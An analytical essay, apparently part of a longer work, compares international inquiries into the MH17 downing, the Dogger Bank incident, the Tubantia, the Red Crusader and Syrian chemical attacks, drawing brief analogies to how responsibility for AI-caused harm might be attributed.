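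The US government accepted that Boeing's MCAS software had caused the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, but by 2022 the evidence was overwhelming. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in the same way, regulators had grounded the type worldwide, and Boeing had admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US regulator about MCAS. Ethiopia and the United States still disputed how much the crew and Boeing's production line had contributed, and each took the view that favored its own side.

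### MH17: the safety investigation

On 17 July 2014 Flight MH17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, broke up over the part of eastern Ukraine where pro-Russian separatists were fighting government forces. All 298 people on board died, most of them Dutch. Four days later Russia voted for a UN Security Council resolution that called for a full, thorough and independent international investigation. Russia still cites that resolution when it objects to the investigations that followed.

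Ukraine, the state of occurrence, delegated the investigation of MH17 to the Netherlands, and the Dutch Safety Board led it. Malaysia, Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia took part. Russia also took part, under an Annex 13 rule that lets a state send a representative if it supplies information on request. All six states could comment on the draft report.

In October 2015, 15 months after the crash, the board reported that a Buk warhead had exploded just outside the cockpit. The Buk is a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system that both Russia and Ukraine possessed. The board calculated that the missile had come from within an area of 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. It did not say who had fired the missile, since that was outside its purpose. It criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace open, although Ukraine had handed it the investigation.

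Russia rejected the report. On the day it was published, Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, presented the results of its own experiments, including one that set off a warhead beside an old airliner. It argued that the missile was an older model that Russia no longer used, fired from a village that Russia said Ukrainian forces had held. But the company accepted that a Buk had hit the aircraft, whereas a year earlier Russian officials had suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet might have been responsible. The disagreement had narrowed to the missile's model and launch site, probably more because investigators had found warhead fragments in the crew's bodies than because of the consultation.

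### The five-state criminal investigation

A separate criminal inquiry set out to identify the people responsible. The Joint Investigation Team consisted of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Ukraine and Malaysia (JURIST, *UN body finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight MH17*, 2025). Malaysia joined some months after the others. The team gathered evidence that a national court could use, and did not vote on a verdict. Its members kept the text of the agreement they worked under secret. In August 2014 a spokesman for Ukraine's prosecutors said the results would be released only if all the members consented. The Dutch government described such confidentiality as normal for joint criminal teams.

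Critics inferred that Ukraine, a possible suspect, could suppress evidence against itself. This is a fair objection to the team's design, since Ukraine also operated Buk missiles and its security service supplied many of the intercepted telephone calls. The members included Ukraine because the crime scene and most of the witnesses were there. Russia, the other possible suspect, had no seat and could only answer requests for legal assistance, though it did hand over some radar data and missile records. This arrangement left the team's findings with a credibility problem that only a court, hearing the defence as well, could reduce.

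In 2016 the team placed the launch site in a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and said the missile launcher had come from Russia and returned there. In May 2018 it identified the launcher as belonging to a Russian army unit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. The unit was the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. A year later Dutch prosecutors charged four men.

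The five states had wanted an international tribunal, and in July 2015 Malaysia proposed one to the Security Council. Eleven of the 15 members voted for it, and Angola, China and Venezuela abstained. Russia called the plan premature and vetoed it. Russia later also vetoed the renewal of the panel investigating chemical attacks in Syria. The MH17 case went to a Dutch court instead.

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergei Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment. The court found that they had arranged for the Buk to be brought to the area and used there. It also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-declared republic from at least May 2014, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*. The court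 rejected the claim that Ukraine had doctored the intercepts.

The fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, was the only one with lawyers in court, and the judges acquitted him for lack of evidence. His acquittal is hard to reconcile with the view that the court merely confirmed what the prosecutors had decided, though it does not prove that the trial was fair to everyone. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia did not accept the verdict and refused to extradite the men.

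The court could not establish who had fired the missile or given the order. The crew probably mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The investigators kept looking for the crew and for those higher up the chain of command. In February 2023 they said there were strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had personally approved supplying the weapon, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. They suspended the inquiry because the remaining answers were in Russia.

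### Finding a state responsible

In March 2022 the Netherlands and Australia also brought a case against Russia itself before the ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body, under a rarely used procedure for disputes between member states. They argued that Russia had broken Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction and lost in March 2023. It withdrew from the proceedings on 17 June 2024, and the Council heard the case without it. Russia said that the Council had refused to order an independent investigation and that most of its members were biased, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*.

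On 12 May 2025 the Council decided for the Netherlands and Australia by secret ballot. According to a Dutch letter to parliament published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), 22 of the 35 eligible members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained. Australia, one of the Council's 36 members, could not vote because the Convention bars parties to a dispute from voting. A decision needed a majority of the whole Council, or 19 votes, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between states.

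The written decision followed on 30 June and ordered the two sides to negotiate reparations. Pezzano (2026) points out in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that ICAO had not published the decision by March 2026, and that the public could read it only because Russia had attached it to its appeal. The published *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for that day also omits the closed part of the meeting. A secret vote protects members from pressure, but it also means that nobody knows why 13 of them declined to support the claim. They may have doubted the evidence or the Council's jurisdiction, or wanted to stay out of the dispute.

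TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports Russia's complaint that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges, and that they adopted an inquiry by hostile states without checking it. The first point is correct. AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and fell six votes short of regaining it in September 2025. But a seat would not have given Russia a vote in this case, and Russia had given up its right to challenge the evidence at the hearings.

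The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion on 9 July 2025, ruling unanimously in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands that Russia was responsible for the destruction of MH17. The court did not need to decide whether the missile crew were Russian soldiers or separatists, because it held Russia answerable for both. It also found that Russia had failed to investigate properly and had added to the suffering of the victims' relatives. The court held the state responsible even though the individual members of the missile crew had still not been identified.

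Russia argued its side at an earlier hearing on whether the court could take the case, but stopped taking part after the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, expelled it in 2022. A Russian law now forbids compliance with the court's later judgments.

### The appeal to the International Court of Justice

In September 2025 Russia appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, and filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. It relies on nine grounds, including the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and whether the conduct was Russia's, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a Russian report of a Foreign Ministry briefing on 5 November. Under the Convention, the appeal suspends the Council's decision, so for now Russia has no duty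 to negotiate.

Russia's broadest argument is that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime. The Council answered that military operations do not breach Article 3 bis if they comply with the law of war. Pezzano argues that an aggressor should not be able to rely on Article 89, but concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has ruled that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. If the judges accept Russia's argument, they could annul the decision without saying who shot down the aircraft.

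The ICJ has already ruled on one case that touched on MH17, Ukraine's claim that Russia had financed terrorism, partly by supplying weapons to the separatists. In its January 2024 judgment, the court held that the treaty on terrorist financing does not cover the supply of weapons, so it did not decide who was responsible for MH17. Kommersant inaccurately describes the judgment as a rejection of the accusations about MH17.

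### What taking part changed

Because Russia was excluded from the criminal team, it could easily argue that the team was biased. But it also rejected the Dutch Safety Board's report, on which it could comment, and abandoned the ICAO case, in which it had a party's full rights. Egypt had a representative throughout the NTSB's investigation and did not accept its conclusion either. In these cases, whom the finding blamed mattered more than whether the government had taken part in the investigation. Neither government accepted that its own pilot or forces had caused the deaths. We don't know whether either would have accepted a finding from a body with equal numbers from each side, since no such body examined either crash.

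Egypt's seat in the investigation did affect the evidence. Its representatives brought knowledge of the crew and the airline, and the NTSB had to answer a specific mechanical theory. In the MH17 case, the five-state team never obtained the orders or the crew list for the Buk. Giving Russia a seat might not have produced them, because Russia would have been giving foreign prosecutors evidence against its own soldiers. The Dutch safety inquiry, where Russia did have a representative, did not pose that risk, but its report went no further than identifying the type of missile and the area it came from.

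Russia is the applicant at the ICJ, so it has good reason to stay until the end. The court's rules also let a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench choose one for the case. Russia has had none since February 2024, so it may appoint a judge with a full vote on its appeal.

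## The Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904 to 1905: a mixed commission that reached a finding

In 1905 a commission examined why Russian warships had fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank, a North Sea fishing ground. One of its voting members was a Russian admiral, who disagreed with his colleagues on the main question but signed their report, and Russia paid compensation.

On the night of 21 October 1904 Russia's Baltic fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its commander, Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received many warnings that torpedo boats might attack him. One of his transports, the Kamchatka, had fallen behind with engine damage. That evening it fired on a Swedish vessel and signalled that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhestvensky estimated that these boats could reach him at about one in the morning.

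At about that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, and then what they took for an unlit torpedo boat approaching at speed. The rocket came from a fleet of about thirty Hull trawlers, whose leader was signalling to the others which side to trawl on. The Russian ships fired for ten to twelve minutes. They sank one trawler, damaged five, killed two fishermen and wounded six. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the Aurora, and then sailed on without stopping to help.

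The shooting brought Britain, Japan's ally, close to war with Russia. France, which was allied to Russia and had just settled its colonial disputes with Britain, suggested an international commission of inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*.

### Going beyond the Hague rules

Such commissions came out of the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The year before, the American battleship Maine had blown up in Havana harbour. A Spanish board and an American board had reached different conclusions about the cause, and the two countries had gone to war. The conference adopted the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (reproduced by the University of Minnesota), which allowed states that disagreed about facts to set up a joint commission by special agreement. The convention recommended this only for disputes "involving neither honour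 nor vital interests". The commission's report could only state facts, and the states were free to decide what to do about it.

Britain and Russia ignored both limits. Under their agreement of 25 November 1904, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), the commission was to report where the responsibility lay and what degree of blame attached to the subjects of either country, or of any other. The reference to other countries came from a late change to the text. According to a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the change removed a presumption that the Russians were guilty. The agreement provided for blaming subjects, not states, so neither government risked a verdict on itself.

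The commission had five members, all senior naval officers. Britain appointed Sir Lewis Beaumont and Russia appointed Fyodor Dubasov. At the two governments' request, France chose Ernest Fournier and the United States chose Charles Davis. Those four picked the fifth, Hermann von Spaun of Austria-Hungary. By the definitions used here, Fournier, Davis and von Spaun were neutral members. Decisions needed a simple majority, so neither side could win without persuading two of the three neutrals. Britain and Russia each also appointed a legal adviser, who had no vote, and an agent to represent it.

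Naval officers could judge what a lookout was likely to see on a dark, misty night. They may also have been inclined to go easy on a fellow admiral.

### The evidence and the vote

The commission sat in Paris, where it heard the trawlermen and Russian naval officers. The British witnesses all said that the boats had carried their proper lights. A Russian officer, Klado, said he had seen torpedo boats among them. Rozhestvensky was by then on his way to the war, but the commissioners had his written report. The captain of a British steamer that the fleet had passed that afternoon described the ships largely as the report did. The commission also learned that another Russian division had come upon the same trawlers shortly before the shooting, turned a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and carried on.

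Each government had promised to supply evidence only to the extent it found possible, so neither had to hand over anything it preferred to keep. Dubasov reportedly told the other members that he had proof of the torpedo boats but did not wish to produce it. This proof would have cleared his own side, so it's hard to believe it amounted to much.

The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the agreement. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905), a dispatch from the American ambassador in London, includes an English translation of their report. The majority found that no torpedo boats had been among or near the trawlers, and that opening fire was therefore not justifiable. It held Rozhestvensky responsible for the firing and its results. It also thought the firing to starboard had gone on too long. Dubasov recorded his conviction that suspicious vessels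 had approached the fleet with hostile intent and provoked the fire.

Even the Russian commissioner accepted that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile, which mattered a great deal in Hull. The commissioners also agreed unanimously that Rozhestvensky had done everything he could to stop his ships firing at boats they had recognised as trawlers. They accepted that he was still uncertain enough about the danger to justify sailing on afterwards, though the majority regretted that he had not reported, as he passed Dover, that the trawlers needed help. On one point the majority, presumably including the Russian commissioner, sided with Russia, finding that Rozhestvensky's standing orders on opening fire were not excessive in wartime.

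The commissioners were much less sure about the cause. They suggested that the lookouts had mistaken the cruiser Aurora, which showed no light from behind, for a torpedo boat, and the shell hits on the Aurora supported this. But they could not establish what the ships had been firing at, or why the firing to port had continued. They could still attribute responsibility, because Rozhestvensky had given the order and whatever his lookouts had seen was not a torpedo boat.

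### Sparing the admiral

The commissioners said in the last paragraph of their report that their findings cast no discredit on the military qualities or the humanity of Rozhestvensky or his men. They never stated a degree of blame, although the two governments had asked for one. London's Daily Express called the result "political, not judicial", according to Papers Past's *The Russian Outrage*. In the Chronicle's view, England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions.

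*The North Sea Outrage*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Otago Witness, available on Papers Past, describes how the wording came about. The newspaper's London correspondent took the account from the Echo de Paris. In this account, Beaumont wanted the report to say that Rozhestvensky had no right to fire, and Davis supported him. Dubasov stood up and said he would not sign such a text. Fournier mediated, and the British and American members gave way.

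The deliberations were secret and the correspondent detested Russia, so the details are doubtful, but the story fits the published text. The threat would have worked because the agreement required every member to sign the report, even though a majority could decide everything. A missing signature would have given Russia an excuse to reject the document. Dubasov seems to have used this to soften the language, though he did not change the majority's view of the torpedo boats.

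Russia accepted the report and paid £65,000, according to The Conversation's *Churkin's promise*. The commission had not ordered any payment and could not have enforced one. The dissent by Russia's admiral on the commission may have helped, because the Russian government could pay without conceding that he had been wrong.

### What the 1907 convention fixed

A second Hague conference revised the rules in the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (Centre for International Law, 1907). A commission now decides by majority unless the parties adopt other rules, and the minutes record any member's refusal to vote. If a member refuses to sign, the report notes this and remains valid, which would have taken away Dubasov's leverage.

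The revised rules on membership apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Each party appoints two members, only one of whom may be its own national, and the four choose an umpire, who presides. If their votes are split, a third state chooses the umpire, and if the parties can't agree on that state, the umpire may be chosen by lot. The old default rule did not limit the number of nationals. But the parties still appoint four of the five members, compared with two of five at Dogger Bank, so a state that relied on the convention's default rules would get a less neutral body than the Dogger Bank commission, which had worked.

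The delegates kept the limit to a statement of facts. The Conversation reports that Russia, which had just lost a case before a commission with wider powers, tried to have it removed. The others refused because they feared that removing it would prepare the way for an international criminal court. States can still agree to go further. In 1918 Germany and Spain accepted in advance the findings of a three-member commission on the Tiger, a Norwegian steamer that a German submarine had stopped off the Spanish coast. The German member signed the report but attached an opinion disputing whether Spain had proved its case, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Steamship Tiger*.

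Not every commission could answer its question. In 1912 three commissioners tried to determine exactly where Italian warships had seized a French mail steamer and fired on two Tunisian boats. France said this had happened in Tunisian waters, and Italy said on the high seas. The commissioners could identify only the zones, which left the dispute open. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Case of the Tavignano, the Camouna and the Gaulois* explains that the two states then went to arbitration, but settled before any ruling when Italy agreed to pay 5,000 francs.

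### The Tubantia: a German member signs

The Dutch liner Tubantia sank in the North Sea on 16 March 1916, while the Netherlands was neutral in the First World War. Germany blamed Britain. Five years later, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to a commission, with a former member of the Swiss government as president and one naval officer each from the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark and Sweden. As at Dogger Bank, each party had one national among the five members.

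The physical evidence was strong. An officer and a lookout had seen the wake of a torpedo just before the explosion, and searchers had found pieces of metal in the liner's lifeboats. Two of the pieces bore the number 2033, which the German navy recognised as that of a torpedo carried by its submarine UB 13.

Germany said that UB 13 had fired this torpedo at a British destroyer ten days earlier and missed, and that the liner had run into it as it drifted. A Dutch expert calculated that currents would have carried it at least 19 nautical miles away by then, and a German expert replied that the calculation ignored the wind. Neither expert persuaded the International Commission of Inquiry (1922), which could not rule out a drifting torpedo. But it gave more weight to the witnesses, partly because Germany could produce only an unauthenticated copy of the submarine's logbook. The original had been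 lost in the retreat from Flanders or the revolution that followed.

The commissioners concluded that a German submarine had torpedoed the ship. They did not decide whether its commander had done so knowingly, and noted that he might have acted against his government's orders. All five signed without dissent. Within weeks Germany had promised to pay an indemnity, according to the Press's *Echo of the War* (1922).

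Like Egypt after the crash of Flight 990, Germany had a technical theory that would clear its own man, and in both cases the investigators found the theory unconvincing. Germany accepted the result. The government that had run the submarine war had fallen in 1918, so its successor had less to defend, and the report did not rule out blaming one officer.

### The Red Crusader: no nationals at all

In May 1961 a Danish fisheries patrol ship, the Niels Ebbesen, arrested the Scottish trawler Red Crusader off the Faroe Islands and put two men aboard. The skipper locked them up and fled, and the Danish captain opened fire. Britain and Denmark set up a commission with no member from either country. According to Hansard (1962), the record of the UK Parliament, its president was the Belgian law professor Charles de Visscher, and the other members were a legal adviser to the French foreign ministry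 and the Dutch inspector-general of shipping. Both governments had agreed to treat the findings as final.

The commission reported in March 1962, four months after it was formed, and found partly against each side. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* recounts that the commission used radar records to place the trawler inside the prohibited zone for 14 minutes with its fishing gear not stowed, but found no proof that it had been fishing. The commission confirmed that the trawler had been arrested and the two Danes locked up. It also judged conduct, holding that neither the escape nor the refusal to stop justified such violent firing.

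The members recorded no disagreement, but their work changed little. The two governments waived all claims against each other and kept their own views of the law, according to Hansard's *Scottish Trawler Red Crusader Incident*. The trawler's owners dropped their claim for compensation, even though the Danish agent had accepted the repair costs as reasonable. Denmark said it did not intend to change its rules on live fire in response to the report, according to Hansard's *Fisheries Danish Inspection Vessels*.

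### Did it work only because nobody wanted a war?

Britain and Russia both had strong reasons to avoid war in 1904. Russia was already fighting Japan, and British commentators who found the report absurdly gentle excused it for keeping the peace. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that genuine accidents very rarely lead to international crises (*Accidentes y crisis*, Spanish translation, 1978). If so, the two governments might have settled without any commission. States that agree to an inquiry have usually already decided that they could accept an unfavorable finding. In the case of the Maine, Spain had proposed a joint inquiry and the United States had refused.

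Still, the result mattered, because a finding against Britain on the main points might have made war more likely. Four days before the report came out, Reuters published a false forecast of such a finding. The Otago Witness reported that British anger was then almost as dangerous as in the days after the shooting.

In all three disputes, the accused government could accept the finding without much harm to itself. The blame fell on an admiral, a submarine commander or a patrol captain, and the government paid a modest sum or nothing. Fear of war can't explain the later cases, because Germany and the Netherlands were not about to fight in 1922, and Britain and Denmark were NATO allies. Accepting responsibility for MH17 would have done Russia more harm, because it would have meant admitting to a war in Ukraine that Russia denied fighting.

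This helps to explain why states have used the procedure so little. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides administrative support for these inquiries, lists five since 1899 in its *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, the last being the Red Crusader. Each one needs a fresh agreement, and finding people can be slow. According to Hansard (1961), a shortage of qualified candidates willing to serve caused the delay in the Red Crusader case. States can also now take disputes to a standing court, and UN bodies can create inquiries without the consent of the accused. Becker (2023) argues in *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry* that such bodies have long dealt with legal questions and accountability, so the small number of Hague commissions understates how often states and organisations have used inquiries.

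The Hague procedure is still available. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has drawn up optional rules for new commissions and offers its services to combinations of states, international organisations and private parties. An AI developer, a deployer and a government could set up a commission together and ask it to determine who was responsible, as Britain and Russia did. All of them would have to agree first, including any that expected to be blamed.

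## Chemical attacks in Syria: a panel without seats for the parties

The UN panel set up to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war had no seats for the Syrian government or its opponents, whereas Britain and Russia each had an admiral on the Dogger Bank commission. Between 2015 and 2017 the panel's three members, all outsiders, blamed government forces for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, the government's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate.

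### Whether, but not who

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 2014 it set up a fact-finding mission for Syria that could confirm only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. The OPCW had agreed the mission's terms with the Syrian government, which would probably not have admitted inspectors who could accuse it.

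This limit became awkward as the evidence grew. By early 2015 the mission had concluded with high confidence that someone was using chlorine repeatedly and systematically as a weapon. Many witnesses had seen or heard helicopters, and only the government was known to be flying them, but the mission could not draw the obvious inference that the government was responsible.

On 7 August 2015 the Security Council created a second body to do so, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. The vote was unanimous, according to UN Press' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015). Russia voted in favour nine days after vetoing a tribunal for Flight MH17. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015) directed the Mechanism to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments that carried out, organised or sponsored the attacks. It could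 investigate only incidents in which the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. Its mandate lasted one year, and the Council could extend it.

### The panel and its scale of evidence

The resolution left recruitment to the UN Secretary-General, in coordination with the head of the OPCW. Virginia Gamba of Argentina led the first panel, with Adrian Neritani of Albania responsible for political matters and Eberhard Schanze of Germany for investigations. By 2017, Edmond Mulet of Guatemala, Judy Cheng-Hopkins of Malaysia and Stefan Mogl of Switzerland had replaced them. All six were neutral members by the definitions used here.

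The panel reached its conclusions by consensus, which gave neither side a veto because no member represented a party. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) set out three grades of evidence that could support a finding: "overwhelming" (highly convincing), "substantial" (very solid) and "sufficient" (credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved). If the evidence was less than "sufficient", the panel would report that it could not reach a finding.

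None of the grades corresponds to a stated probability, so they are hard to compare with the standards of a civil or criminal court. In its main reports of 2016 and 2017, the panel described its evidence as sufficient whenever it named someone. It therefore used the scale more to decide which cases to leave open than to distinguish strong findings from weaker ones.

The Mechanism had a formal right of access to any place, person or material in Syria that it had reasonable grounds to want, but in practice it could not compel anyone to hand over documents or give an interview. It sent requests to 28 states, and complained that some countries in the region had not contributed more. Syria repeatedly failed to supply the flight logs the panel asked for in 2016. The fighting kept investigators away from the attack sites, and some of the attacks were more than two years old.

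The panel also accepted the fact-finding mission's evidence "as is", without checking the reliability of its sources or methods. This saved time, but any weakness in the mission's work could carry over into the attribution.

### Six attributions in eleven cases

The Mechanism examined nine attacks in its first year and two more in 2017. A table by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the six for which the Mechanism named who was responsible.

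Three of these were chlorine attacks that the panel attributed to government forces. Chlorine was available to every side, so the panel had to rely on how it had been delivered. Experts estimated that the improvised barrel bombs weighed 350 to 400 kg, which meant only a helicopter could have dropped them. The government pointed out that it had lost six airbases and had left 15 helicopters at one of them, nine still able to fly. The panel found no evidence that opposition groups had flown any of these helicopters at the places and times of the attacks, and thought Syria's air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed any that flew.

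The government said that the opposition had fired a projectile from the ground in Talmenes on 21 April 2014, but the damage did not fit that account. In Sarmin, on 16 March 2015, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and the gas killed a family of six. The government told the panel that none of its aircraft had flown that day but gave no supporting evidence, and other sources confirmed helicopter flights. A helicopter also dropped a device on Qmenas the same day. In August 2016 the panel could not tell whether that device had held chlorine or explosives. After further investigation it attributed this attack to government forces too, according to Al-Bab, a website on Middle Eastern politics.

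The panel blamed Islamic State for two attacks with sulphur mustard, a chemical that blisters the skin. In Marea, on 21 August 2015, witnesses and other sources described about 50 artillery shells coming from territory the group held, several of them filled with the chemical. The Syrian government had reported the other attack, at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The mortar shells used there had a range of one to two kilometres, so only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces were close enough to have fired them. The shells had come from the direction of Islamic State's positions, and the panel had no evidence that the Syrian Democratic Forces had ever used the chemical.

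In the other five cases the panel did not name anyone. It could not link the remnants from one attack on the town of Kafr Zita to a particular crater, because people had moved them before anyone documented the site. It also reported that someone appeared to have planted munition remnants at some impact sites, and that some videos showed other places or ordinary explosions. These findings counted against the government's accusers, which makes it harder to argue that the panel simply took their side.

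### Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. The fact-finding mission traced the sarin to a crater in a road. The Mechanism considered eight explanations and concentrated on two: that an aircraft had dropped a bomb, or that someone had set off a device on the ground to frame the government. Syria supported the ground-device explanation and suggested an explosive charge of no more than 10 kg beside a 25-litre container of sarin.

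Three forensic and defence institutes and two individual experts studied images of the crater, which was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep. There was little damage around it, even to a metal cabinet a few metres away. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), a charge of the size Syria suggested would have done much more damage. A heavy, liquid-filled bomb with only a small bursting charge would leave a crater like this one. The photographs also showed a piece of casing buried deep in the crater, and a filler cap that was "uniquely consistent" with Syrian chemical bombs. The panel could not completely rule out a device on the ground, but considered it less likely.

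The chemical evidence did not depend on the crater's shape. Syria made sarin by mixing alcohol with a chemical called DF shortly before use. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the country's declared stockpile in 2014, and a laboratory compared their impurities with those in soil and other samples from Khan Shaykhun. All the samples contained phosphorus hexafluoride. Tests showed that this impurity forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is difficult to handle, and that distillation does not remove the impurity. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained a second impurity. When the laboratory used it in making sarin, it produced two more of the markers found in the town.

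The panel concluded that the DF had very probably come from Syria, but added that this did not show who had released the sarin. Matching an attack to a particular AI model likewise does not identify the user.

The weakest evidence concerned the aircraft. Syria supplied copies of logbooks from the Shayrat airbase, which recorded two flights at the time of the attack but against other targets. One pilot said he had come no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. The government said the other had since been shot down and was missing. A weapons expert told the Mechanism that a bomb released at that distance could have hit the town, depending on height and speed. But the Mechanism found nothing that specifically confirmed or excluded an attack by a jet from Shayrat.

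The government's accounts also conflicted. In April 2017 it said publicly that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday. An air force representative later told investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day. Two authenticated videos, filmed between 6.42 and 6.52 am, show explosions in the town and include the sound of an aircraft.

The panel's report, which went to the Council on 26 October 2017, stated that the panel was "confident" that Syria was responsible. That seems right, because anyone staging the attack would have needed Syrian DF, parts of a Syrian bomb and a way to imitate a bomb's impact, and would have had to do it while Syrian jets were in the air nearby. But hospital records showed that 57 patients had been admitted before the attack. The panel did not investigate this and could not say whether it reflected staging or poor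 record-keeping in the chaos. It decided that the irregularities did not undermine its conclusion, but checking them would have removed one of the critics' better arguments.

### The objections and the panel's answers

Russia had been criticising the panel's sources since the panel's first findings. In September 2016 Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior foreign ministry official, told TASS that the conclusions rested entirely on accounts from the armed opposition and its sympathisers. Syria set out its objections in Ja'afari's *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative* (2016). According to Al-Bab, the Syrian government complained that the panel had relied on "unprofessional and politicised" reports by the fact-finding mission, and argued that Syria had no reason to use a weapon as outdated as chlorine.

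Ulyanov exaggerated, because the panel also had expert analysis of the damage and information about flights. But the panel had conceded that much of its information on craters and munitions came from first responders, medical staff and monitoring groups, and that witnesses independent of them were hard to find. Mulet told the Council in November 2017 that the Mechanism had cross-checked witness statements, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The chemical comparison for Khan Shaykhun did not depend on any witness's account of an aircraft.

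Another objection was that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. The panel replied that someone had filled the crater with concrete, and that the danger of visiting a town controlled by the Nusra Front, a jihadist group, outweighed what a visit could still reveal. In October 2017 a technical team went to Shayrat but took no samples. The panel thought it was unlikely to find traces of one chemical bomb on a base of about ten square kilometres. A negative result would have proved little, but taking samples might have made the finding easier to defend.

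The strongest objection concerned chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. Unidentified people had taken the bomb fragments from the crater, and the panel agreed that this reduced the fragments' value. It gave more weight to the experts' analysis of the crater, based partly on photographs taken within about three hours of the attack. Syria accepted that the crater contained sarin, but argued that the traces still there ten days later showed that a crude device had failed to disperse it all.

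Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-UN JIM's Leaked Report on Khan Sheikhoun Tells Us* (2017) dismissed the Russian and Syrian accounts as fabrications. The panel was more cautious, but its conclusion had support from the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria, which also had no members from the parties and had blamed the Syrian air force in September.

### Three vetoes

In autumn 2016, the Security Council extended the panel's mandate for a few weeks while members argued, then renewed it for a year on 17 November, as the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fact Sheet* (2018) records. Russia voted for the renewal, although the panel had by then blamed Syria's forces for three attacks.

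On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, Russia vetoed an American proposal to extend the Mechanism for another year. Russia said the Council should read the report first. Eleven of the 15 members voted in favour, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, which also had 11 votes. A rival Russian draft would have kept the Mechanism but required it to set aside the Khan Shaykhun finding and investigate again. It received four votes. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more time for talks. Twelve members supported it, but Russia vetoed it.

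In the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, a chemist and former UN inspector attributed the vetoes to deep concern about the quality of the investigation. The hospital records show that some of the criticism was fair. But Russia had accepted the same panel structure and much the same methods a year earlier. Judging by its own draft, Russia could have accepted a panel that re-examined the finding, but not the finding itself.

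### A team beyond the veto

In June 2018, two months after a chemical attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed a two-thirds majority of those voting and no state had a veto, so it passed despite opposition from Russia and Syria.

The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates only cases where the fact-finding mission found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Mechanism had not reported. The team is part of the OPCW's staff, and no party to a case appoints any of its members. It uses a single standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe, which lawyers usually treat as less demanding than "more likely than not". OPCW (2026) describes the team as a non-judicial body that establishes facts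 and leaves decisions on criminal guilt or breaches of the treaty to others.

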